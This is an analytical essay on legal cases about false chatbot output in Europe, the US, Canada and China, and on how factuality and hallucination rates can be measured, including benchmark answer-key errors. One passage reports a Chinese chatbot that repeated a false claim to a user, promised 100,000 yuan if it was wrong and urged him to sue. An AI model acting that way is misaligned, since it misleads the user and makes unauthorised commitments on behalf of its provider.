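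The second complaint concerns a private person, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. He has never been accused of any crime, but he does have three sons, and the answer named his real home town. noyb (2025) asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and *fine-tune* the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about him, and suggests a fine. It concedes that OpenAI has since released a model with web search, which may make the story less likely to recur.

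The Norwegian complaint argues that OpenAI broke the law because the output was false and OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to prevent that. It does not address which steps were reasonable or whether OpenAI had taken them. The Austrian complaint concerns a much less serious error, a wrong birthday rather than a false claim of murder, but it is stronger on this point because OpenAI knew the birthday was wrong and declined to correct it.

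OpenAI warns users that its output may not always be accurate, which changes what they believe but not the data that the accuracy principle covers. noyb treats the warning as an admission that the product can't comply with the principle. A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a related view in a preliminary 2024 report. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes its conclusion that OpenAI's transparency measures help to prevent misunderstandings but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

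Neither complaint has led to a decision. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and a complaints unit of the Irish authority received it in January 2025. Noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending in late October 2026. The Irish authority has also taken the lead on the Norwegian complaint, which was pending in late November, according to noyb's page for that case.

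### Why the Italian fine failed

Both cases went to Ireland because of the GDPR's *one-stop shop*, under which a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its main establishment on 15 February 2024. In November 2024 the Italian authority nevertheless fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Rome's civil court annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

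The Italian authority had argued that it could still punish infringements completed before February 2024, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists, and the Italian decision came almost nine months too late. The court added that the distinction would make an authority's power to act depend on the nature of the infringement, so someone would have to examine the infringement before knowing which authority was entitled to do so.

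Because the Tribunale di Roma annulled the order on this ground, it did not rule on the others, including whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data or had informed people properly. It could hardly have settled the accuracy question in any case, because the fine was for infringements concerning a data breach, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an earlier order to run a campaign, not the accuracy principle. The annulment is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's answers comply with the GDPR. It still has a considerable practical effect, because the Irish authority now has even more of the responsibility for deciding what accuracy means for a chatbot.

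### Google's own words in Munich

Defamation and related laws protect reputation, and courts have already applied them to generated text. On 20 January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam) produced an AI Overview, a generated summary shown above the search results. It stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, included signs of the alleged scam and advice for victims, and connected the publisher to companies that run subscription traps. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), which analyses the written judgment, reports that none of the linked sources made this connection. The first source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

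The publisher and a related company applied for an injunction. Google relied on rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that make a search engine liable only once someone has notified it of an obvious violation. It also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links, and that the texts had since disappeared.

The Munich Regional Court I rejected all three arguments on 28 May 2026. The earlier rulings protect search engines because they point to what others have written, whereas the overview was a new text with its own structure and claims found in no source. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publishers would have had no one to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claims. The court also noted that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, and had not done so even after the publishers' lawyer wrote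 on 2 February. A similar text appeared on 10 February.

The court applied a doctrine from press law to the question of checking the links. Someone who reads only a newspaper's front page may take a self-contained statement there at face value, and the publisher can't avoid liability by pointing out that further research would have refuted it. The overview was also self-contained, and nothing in it suggested it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to verify every overview, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

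The injunction carries fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it does not cover everything the publishers objected to. Google had to prove that the seriously damaging claims were true and could not, particularly since a trade association had stated in an affidavit that the alleged connection did not exist. The court considered another claim, about cooperation with a debt-collection agency, too harmless to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to show that it was false. They failed, and Google may repeat it. A false claim is therefore not automatically unlawful, and whether a court finds a claim true or false may depend on which side has to supply the evidence.

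A Google spokesperson told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and that the ruling was not yet final. The claim about accuracy may well be right, but the court ruled on particular sentences, and German law allows an order against a false statement without proof of fault. The judgment is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. The court's reasoning may not extend to every chatbot, since one that answers without a search has no linked sources to compare with the answer.

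### An accusation that nobody believed

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the US state of Georgia decided on 19 May 2025, warnings had the opposite effect. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT first answered that it could not open his link, but after further requests it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit did not concern Walters. The ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, reported that Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and that he never published it.

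OpenAI cited its warnings and evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. The court dismissed the case on three independent grounds, which the law professor Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, the output wasn't defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings, would not have taken it as stating "actual facts". Second, Walters had not shown fault. Third, he had admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

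Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false claims. The court replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how much care it had taken, which would be strict liability rather than negligence. To win, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert called the company's precautions "industry-leading", and Walters did not challenge this. Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by the industry standard, because a company that large more or less sets the standard itself.

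Walters does not establish that a disclaimer protects providers in general, because the only reader in that case was a sceptical journalist with inside knowledge of the foundation. A different reader might have believed the story and passed it on. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. Greater accuracy adds to the problem. People who notice an error in every tenth answer learn to check, but those who notice one in a thousand probably stop checking and will then believe a false accusation.

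According to Tedone, a claim in England might also fail on similar facts, though perhaps for a different reason. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it. Because answers vary from user to user, a claimant may not be able to find out how many people received the false answer.

### The campus that did not exist

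The Hangzhou Internet Court's December 2025 case involved no damage to reputation. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he pasted in the university's own admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

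The provider argued that the promise wasn't its own, that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing. The court agreed on every point. It found that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a binding promise, and that nothing showed the provider had meant to make one through it. A Canadian tribunal reached a different result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), described in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). An airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. But that chatbot was answering questions about the airline's fares on the airline's own website, where a customer has good reason to rely on the answer.

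The Hangzhou court then had to choose between strict liability, which Chinese law applies to defective products, and liability for fault. It classified the chatbot as a service and chose fault. One reason, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an account in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, was that such a service has no specific purpose and no reasonable, workable standard for inspecting its quality. An inspector can show that a scale is defective by comparing its error with a limit, but there was no comparable limit for the chatbot. A credible accuracy standard for such systems would weaken that part of the argument for fault-based liability.

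CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, lists three duties that followed from the fault standard. A provider must strictly review illegal and harmful content. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with additional warnings where someone's safety or property is at stake. It must also use industry-standard technical measures to improve accuracy, with higher requirements in fields such as healthcare. The provider had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It had also used *retrieval grounding*, which means fetching documents and having the model answer from them. The court counted both as reasonable care. Liang also offered no evidence of a loss, and neither side appealed.

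Warnings were only one part of the provider's care in Hangzhou, whereas in Georgia they helped determine whether the statement was defamatory at all. The Hangzhou court's reliance on retrieval grounding is more questionable. The provider's use of it showed that the provider had adopted a common technique, but not how many errors the technique prevented in this product. A provider could install it badly and still cite it in court.

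### What an error rate can prove

A measured error rate could fill that gap. It can't make a false statement true, but where liability depends on fault it can show whether the provider's precautions work. For this purpose the test has to cover the kind of question that caused the harm. Canadian privacy regulators made a similar point in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which examined two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had evaluated their answers on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never assessed the general accuracy of what they produced about individuals. The federal regulator and those of Alberta and British Columbia found a breach of the duty of accuracy, partly for this reason and partly because the warnings were too weak and users often had no good way to check an answer. (British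 Columbia's finding was narrower, because its law is.)

The finding also counteracts the incentive for providers not to measure their errors, because under the Canadian approach, failing to measure can itself be part of the breach. A provider that measures its errors creates a record that a claimant's lawyer can use, particularly if it shows a high error rate on questions about people and the provider did nothing about it. If only measured errors could count against a provider, its safest policy would be not to measure them.

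Once someone has reported a specific false claim, the general error rate matters much less than whether the system repeats that claim. A provider can test this by asking the relevant question many times. If 3,000 independent repetitions produce no false accusation, the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. For a publisher whose name people search for 1,000 times a day, that could still mean up to about one false accusation a day, so a careful provider would run more repetitions or block the claim outright. The test could help the provider even under an injunction like the one in Munich. A German court can order a company to stop without finding it at fault, but can fine it for a repetition only if it was at fault. A thorough test would be good evidence that it was not.

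## What would be measured in an open-ended answer?

A provider that wants to show its error rate to a court or an authority must first decide what counts as an error and what to divide the errors by. The law on shop scales settles this by setting limits in grams at stated loads. No law does so for generated text, and two systems can rank in opposite orders depending on which definition testers use.

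### Right, wrong and declined

Short factual questions are the simplest case because each has one expected answer. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions that OpenAI released in 2024, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Replies such as "I don't know" count as not attempted.

Suppose two systems take a 100-question test. System A answers all of the questions and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. System B gets 80 right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 18. In the last three rows of the table, a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing.

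| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Errors per attempted question | 10% | 2.4% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Points, with 1 deducted per error | 80 | 78 |
| Points, with 4 deducted per error | 50 | 72 |
| Points, with 9 deducted per error | 0 | 62 |

System A answers more questions correctly, but B is wrong much less often when it does answer. B scores higher than A once more than 1.25 points are deducted per error. At 9 points per error, A's 10 errors cancel out its 90 right answers, and it scores the same as a system that declines every question. Which system is more accurate therefore depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. A is clearly better for a pub quiz, but most people would choose B for drug doses.

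The F-score favours guessing. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For C correct answers in M attempts at N questions, it equals 2C/(N + M). One more attempt adds 1 to M and, with probability p, adds 1 to C, so it raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current score. System B, which scores 0.88, would gain by guessing whenever it was more than 44% sure, even if the guess was more likely to be wrong than right.

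A provider that publishes the counts of right, wrong and declined answers lets each customer apply a penalty that suits their use. An error rate alone is easy to manipulate, because a system can bring it close to zero by declining every difficult question.

### Why a test-taker should guess

Most tests report only the share of right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps to explain why language models still invent facts. If declining to answer scores zero, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. To maximise its score, a system should therefore guess a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, rather than say that it doesn't know. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still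 score "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2 by mistake) and 9 points for 90%.

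The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it only describes the best strategy for a test-taker, which may differ from what a real model learns in training. The paper bases its argument on how common right-or-wrong tests are, and it includes no experiment in which hallucinations fell after developers changed the scoring. Other factors could also encourage hallucinations, such as human raters who prefer confident answers.

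Kalai and colleagues also expect some errors before any test-taking starts, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from the rest of its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. It would therefore be unreasonable for lawmakers to require a right answer to every question, and fairer to require a low rate of errors among the answers a system does give.

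Models may not follow a stated penalty. Kalai and the same co-authors developed the proposal in a 2026 article in *Nature*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that, in their case study, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

Moon then tested 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the figure by less than one percentage point, though larger models may respond better. A tester who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that the models had become cautious about errors, when they had mostly reacted to the wording,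 which in metrology would be called an influence quantity.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer from fetched documents, avoids this problem by not telling the products about the penalty for errors. It deducts 4 points per error when scoring the answers, so a system does best by answering only when it is at least 80% sure. This suits a legal test better because people who ask a chatbot about a dose don't include a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues object to unstated penalties because developers would struggle to agree on the right threshold if the instructions didn't state one. An authority could meet that objection by telling the provider the penalty but leaving it out of the questions.

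### Splitting a long answer into claims

A page of prose can be partly right, so it needs a different kind of score. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for most later methods. A language model splits a generated biography into short statements of one fact each. A search then finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a model judges whether they support each statement. The score is the share of supported statements. When human annotators checked the statements, the ChatGPT of that time scored 58%.

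Two methods from 2024 covered a wider range of subjects. SAFE, from Google DeepMind, checks each claim with several Google searches and also accounts for the number of facts in an answer. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, because most answers mix facts with advice and opinion. In 2025, VeriFastScore trained a single model to split an answer into claims and check them in one pass, which makes it 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. VeriFact, also from 2025, repairs claims that lose part of their meaning when a model extracts them from a paragraph.

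None of these methods has a natural unit for a claim, so an answer's accuracy score, unlike a scale's error in grams, depends on how the evaluator divides up what is being measured. Take the sentence "Ana Reis, a Portuguese engineer born in Porto, designed the bridge, which opened in 1912", and suppose that only the year is wrong. A coarse split gives two claims, that Reis designed the bridge and that it opened in 1912, so the sentence is 50% right. A finer split adds that Reis was an engineer, was Portuguese and was born in Porto, which makes the same sentence 80% right.

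Testers must also choose between counting claims and counting answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being free of errors (0.95^20). At 99% per claim, that chance is 82%. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported that the reasoning version had a 65% lower share of false claims than its predecessor, o3, and a 78% lower share of answers with at least one major false claim. An advertisement could use either figure to describe the same improvement.

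Even a perfect count of false claims ignores what an answer leaves out. Suppose a user asks for an overview of a disease, and a good answer would contain 30 facts. The system makes 20 claims, of which 18 are supported, and all 18 are among the expected facts. Three figures describe the result:

- Precision, here the share of the system's claims that are right, is 18/20 = 0.90.
- Recall, the share of the expected facts that the answer contains, is 18/30 = 0.60.
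- F1, which combines them, is 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.72.

The weak point in this calculation is the choice of 30 expected facts. The SAFE evaluation used a fixed number, such as 64, instead of a list of facts. With 64 expected facts, the same answer has a recall of 0.28 and an F1 of 0.43. With 18, it has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. When the number is fixed, any true claim also counts toward recall, so an answer could reach full recall with trivia. FactRBench, a test published with VeriFact, uses lists of expected facts drawn from human answers and from advanced language models. A list is better than a number, but someone has to decide what belongs on it, and a doctor's list for a disease may differ from a patient's.

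### What a count of claims misses

Recall gives all 30 facts equal weight, so an answer about a painkiller loses one thirtieth of its recall if it omits that the drug is dangerous with a common blood thinner. An answer can also mislead without omitting anything on the list. "The director resigned in May. In June, auditors found money missing" may be two true claims about unrelated events, but most readers will suspect the director of theft. A method that checks each sentence separately will miss this false suggestion because it comes from the two sentences together. VeriFact tries to recover relations between facts, but an implied accusation is harder to extract than a stated one.

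Errors also differ in the harm they do. In the overview of the disease, the two wrong claims might be the year of its discovery and the name of a researcher, or the dose and how often to take it. A tester could give dangerous claims more weight. If the two wrong claims are the dangerous ones and each counts ten times as much as any other claim, the share of right claims falls from 0.90 to 18/38, or 0.47. The weighted score may be closer to what a patient cares about, but no experiment can show that the weight should be ten rather than five or fifty. If a law requires accuracy, an authority could set the weights for one narrow use.

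Precision also rewards vagueness. "The bridge opened in the early twentieth century" is safer than "The bridge opened in 1921", but methods that only count claims treat each as one true claim. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, a birthday "sometime in autumn". Vagueness is sometimes the honest choice, and metrologists handle it well by reporting a result together with its uncertainty, so a reader can see that ±50 g is less exact than ±0.5 g.

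Truth isn't the right standard for some text. A user who asks for a short story wants invented events, so a sentence about a dragon can be fine there even though it would be false in a zoology essay. Opinions such as "the bridge is ugly" have no truth value for a grader to check. VeriScore sensibly leaves them out, but anyone reporting a score that covers only half of an answer's sentences should disclose that. Sometimes the grader can't tell what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the system answers about mobiles, so its claims may all be true but useless to the user.

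On contested matters, a tester can check whether an answer attributes each view correctly. For example, a tester can check the statement "The central bank expects the policy to raise unemployment" even if economists disagree about the policy. But this test doesn't show whether the views themselves are true, and an answer can pass it while presenting a fringe position as equal to the mainstream.

These problems limit what a score can measure, but they don't make it useless. "Factual accuracy: 90%" has no definite meaning. A provider could instead declare that 90% of the checkable claims in its system's answers agreed with the official medicine leaflets on a stated date. It would specify that the questions came from adults, were in English and concerned medicines on a given national list, and it would name the method used to split the answers into claims. The result would be a measurand, like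 the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but it would be much narrower than what most people would understand by an accurate chatbot.

### True or false as a nominal property

Marking a claim as true or false assigns it to a class, much as a blood test assigns a person to a blood group, so it seems to be an examination of a nominal property. The draft fourth edition of the metrology vocabulary has a chapter on such properties, and JCGM took the chapter's terms mainly from a 2018 vocabulary for clinical laboratories.

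An earlier draft, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), came close to the machine-learning idea of accuracy. It used *examination accuracy* as one name for the probability that the class someone finds matches the reference class. If a person examines a cube five times and calls it a cube four times and a prism once, the figure for "cube" is 0.8. Classification accuracy could then be a number, whereas measurement accuracy is not a quantity under the current edition. In the 2026 ISO/IEC draft, the entry has become *examination uncertainty*. That draft also drops an earlier plan to widen the definition of metrology to include examinations, though it adds notes on their growing importance.

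One comment on the draft proposed instead to treat classification as ordinary measurement and delete the chapter. JCGM's working group refused, partly because the idea of a "nominal quantity" would contradict a century of tradition. For factuality, the dispute is mostly about terminology, because the share of claims marked true is a quantity under either view.

A more serious question is whether truth is the kind of property the chapter covers. In the 2023 draft, JCGM limits the vocabulary to empirical properties and excludes mathematical ones, such as how many divisors a number has. A blood group is a property of the blood, but the truth of "The bridge opened in 1921" depends on both the sentence and when the bridge opened. A grader normally has only records to examine. The chapter applies more easily to a relation between two texts, such as whether the city archive's records support the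 claim, and other people can repeat that examination. The draft's examples also allow for judgement by people and software, since they include specialists who recognise tumours under a microscope and a neural network that reads handwriting.

Testers also need to agree on how to count each class of claim. Suppose a grader compares 20 claims with an archive and finds that it supports 16, contradicts 1 and contains nothing about the other 3. The system scores 80% if unsupported claims count as errors and 94% if they are left out. The lower figure better fits the earlier definition of a hallucination as a false or unsupported claim. But a reader of a biography might reasonably object to counting a true fact as an error just because the archive omits it.

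The chapter therefore gives factuality a modest place in metrology. It is well suited to checking single claims against a named source and sorting them into agreed classes. JCGM concedes in the 2023 draft that metrologists understand the reliability of examinations less well than measurement uncertainty, and that any requirements for conformity assessment have to be stated case by case. The chapter does not help with omissions or misleading emphasis, because these are properties of the whole answer and of its effect on a reader.

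### Should testers copy physicists or social scientists?

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things such as ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science with four levels, which could apply to factuality as follows:

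| Level | What it contains | Example for a medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Being truthful, complete, up to date and not misleading |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition | Share of checkable claims that agree with the official leaflets |
| Measurement instruments | The tools and procedures | Questions, instructions for splitting answers, the grader, the formula for the score |
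| Measurements | The results | 0.90 |

Their main complaint is that machine-learning researchers go from a concept to an instrument without first defining the concept precisely. They give the example of two well-known tests for stereotypes, whose makers offered only broad definitions and left the details to paid online workers. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype, and they could reach different answers. Factuality tests have the same weakness when the only definition of a claim is in the instructions to the model that splits the text. A pharmacist could have useful views on whether a missing warning should count as an error, but is unlikely to find the line of code that determines this. If the definition is in a separate document, the pharmacist can challenge it before anyone builds the test.

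A disputed concept has no reference value against which to check the instrument. Wallach and colleagues therefore collect several kinds of evidence for *validity*, meaning that a test measures what its makers say it measures. One is whether the definition covers the most important parts of the concept. A definition of factuality that doesn't count omissions would probably fail that check for medicines. Another is whether the results agree with those of other validated instruments. VeriFastScore's developers found a correlation with VeriScore of 0.94 when they compared whole systems and 0.80 for individual answers. This is good evidence that the faster method can replace the slower one, but both could share the same mistakes.

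Another of their checks concerns the consequences of measuring. For example, some argue that right-or-wrong scoring encourages systems to guess, which might make them worse even if the scores are correct.

A metrologist could reply that many claims, such as the date a statute came into force, don't depend on a contested concept like democracy. Treating them as if they did would give providers an excuse never to accept a limit. The social-science framework also has no equivalent of a maximum permissible error. Wallach and colleagues say that a test should be "sufficiently valid", with stronger evidence where the stakes are high, but admit that there is no definitive answer to how much is enough. A legal requirement would eventually have to settle that question.

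Metrologists' methods only work once the quantity being measured has been defined. In the eighteenth century, mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. Building them better could not show which was right, because nobody had an independent definition of temperature. Similarly, without a definition of accuracy, more careful grading of an AI system's answer can't settle whether a missing warning is an inaccuracy.

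Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, would use metrology for physical signals from the hardware and methods closer to psychological testing for a model's behaviour. All of factuality would then fall under the psychological methods, which seems too simple. Quoting a statute word for word is behaviour, but two inspectors with the official text would nearly always agree on whether a legal assistant had done it. There may never be a reference value, however, for whether a biography is fair to its subject. It makes more sense to choose the method by type of claim. People who know the use and its risks should first define what is to be measured, as Wallach and colleagues propose. Inspectors can then use metrological methods wherever the definition leaves them little room to disagree.

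Published tests often don't clearly define what they measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading AI conferences in *Measuring what matters*. Roughly half tested abstract qualities, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition, and only half justified the assumption that they measured what they should. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, and 38% reused existing benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that a model has already seen the questions in training.

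The review covers research benchmarks of every kind, and a test of dates or doses may well be more clearly defined than a test of harmlessness. The review also can't show that the scores are wrong, since a badly justified test may still measure what it is meant to. Still, a provider that picks a research benchmark for its Article 15 declaration has a roughly even chance of choosing one whose makers gave no reason to think it measures what its name suggests.

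## What reference could a factuality score be traced to?

Even a well-defined factuality test needs an answer key. The key serves the same purpose as the inspector's weight, so someone has to be able to show where its answers came from.

### From an archive to a score

Suppose a test asks what year a bridge opened, and a record in the city archive gives the year as 1921. Someone writes "1921" in the answer key, a grader compares the system's answer with the key, and a formula turns the marks into a score. This is the nearest thing to a traceability chain for a fact. To count as one, it would need documentation and a stated uncertainty at every step.

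In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and report that it is often difficult to trace who produced a benchmark's data, when and how. They note that the word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove from which surveyors measured heights. A factuality score based on untraceable data is hard to check, as a height would be if the surveyor couldn't find the groove.

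OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has better documentation than most such sets. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that one annotator wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting web page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites.

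However, two websites aren't always independent sources. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and many other sites copy from it. If two sites each get 1% of dates wrong independently, both will be wrong about the same date only once in 10,000 cases. If one copied the other, both will be wrong once in 100 cases, so the second source doesn't make the answer more reliable.

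Wei and colleagues also estimated the error in their answer key. They gave 1,000 random questions to a third annotator, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of these were actually right, 7 were incomplete, and in 6 the annotator had contradicted their own source. The remaining 28 revealed faults in the data, so Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of around 3%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9% to 4%. The estimate also leaves out any error that all three annotators took from the same web page.

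Some faults came from reputable sources that contradict each other. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up version, also found that some of the supporting web addresses were invalid or irrelevant, which is like losing the calibration certificate for a weight.

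### Where the chain ends

The chain is strongest when the official record creates the fact. A European regulation enters into force on a certain day because its published text sets that day, so no further evidence could show that the text has the date wrong.

Most records only report an event. If a city archive lists the year a bridge opened, the clerk may have written down the wrong year, or the bridge may have carried traffic before the official ceremony. A historian can compare the entry with old newspapers but still has to judge which document to believe.

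Measured facts can connect to the ordinary chains of metrology, but this helps less than one might expect. The answer key in SimpleQA Verified gives the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, as 33.7738° and accepts anything from 33.7586° to 33.8022°. That range is nearly 5 km wide, about a thousand times the usual error of a phone's satellite positioning. The uncertainty is definitional because a city covers an area and has no exact longitude, so a more accurate satellite wouldn't narrow the range.

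For questions such as which drug to try first, the reference is expert consensus. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) raises the question of who gets to decide that an annotation is incorrect, and mentions a majority vote as one solution. A vote produces an entry for the answer key, but the entry doesn't show whether the experts split 5–0 or 3–2. The kilogram also depends on an agreed figure, but experts can disagree about hard questions by more than the difference between two competing AI systems' scores.

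On contested matters, such as the effect of a minimum wage, a factuality score can be traced only to a record of who holds which view, for example a central bank's published forecast.

### Finding the wrong answers in a key

An answer key can be unreliable even after experts have reviewed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 very difficult questions, developed through a process that included expert review. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, then checked the chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers later did their own check and put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%,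 or 25% with a stricter way of counting.

One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer in the key was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably neither a gas nor noble. The question's author could reply that it belongs to the noble gas column of the periodic table. No record or experiment settles this, because the dispute is about what "noble gas" means.

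The way auditors look for errors affects how many they find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of models on statistics exams, describes a low-effort method of rechecking only the questions that one model or none answered correctly. This method misses errors in the answer key that the models share, because those questions are not rechecked. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which used an algorithm to select suspicious items for people to check, calls its error counts a lower bound for a similar reason.

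Random samples avoid this problem. For *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), one researcher corrected a random sample of 600 database questions from a set called BIRD, and a second verified the corrections. For MMLU-Redux (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts re-mark questions from MMLU, then the most widely used exam for language models.

| Answer key | Items with a problem | How auditors found them |
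|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | About 3% | A third person answered 1,000 random questions |
| MMLU | About 6.5% | Experts re-marked a sample from each of many subjects |
| High-school statistics exam | 2 of 25 multiple-choice questions | People rechecked questions that nearly all models missed |
| SimpleQA, 1,218 questions chosen partly for difficulty | 8.3% removed, then 3.9% of the rest | Haas and colleagues used models with web search to find conflicting sources |
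| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | About 29% (FutureHouse) or 18% (organisers) | People and AI tools checked the literature; experts reviewed the questions again |
| BIRD | 62% | One researcher corrected 600 random items and another checked them |

These rates aren't directly comparable, since some count ambiguous questions and others count only wrong answers. The BIRD items were also for training models, not testing them.

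Difficult tests tend to have more errors, even when their writers are careful, because selecting for difficulty also selects for mistakes. This effect grows as models improve. Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models failed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key. If models answer 80% of the other 980 correctly, 196 of these survive the filter. Nearly all of the 20 bad questions survive too, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. This raises the error rate from 2% to about 9%. With better models that answer 95% correctly, only 49 good questions survive, and the rate is 29%. (That this equals FutureHouse's figure is a coincidence.)

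*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit of the same exam, had experts check all 2,500 questions with help from models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which graders ignore, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% had a clearly wrong answer, which experts can find by working the problem again. In engineering and the humanities, experts could show almost none of the doubtful answers to be wrong, and around three quarters remained uncertain.

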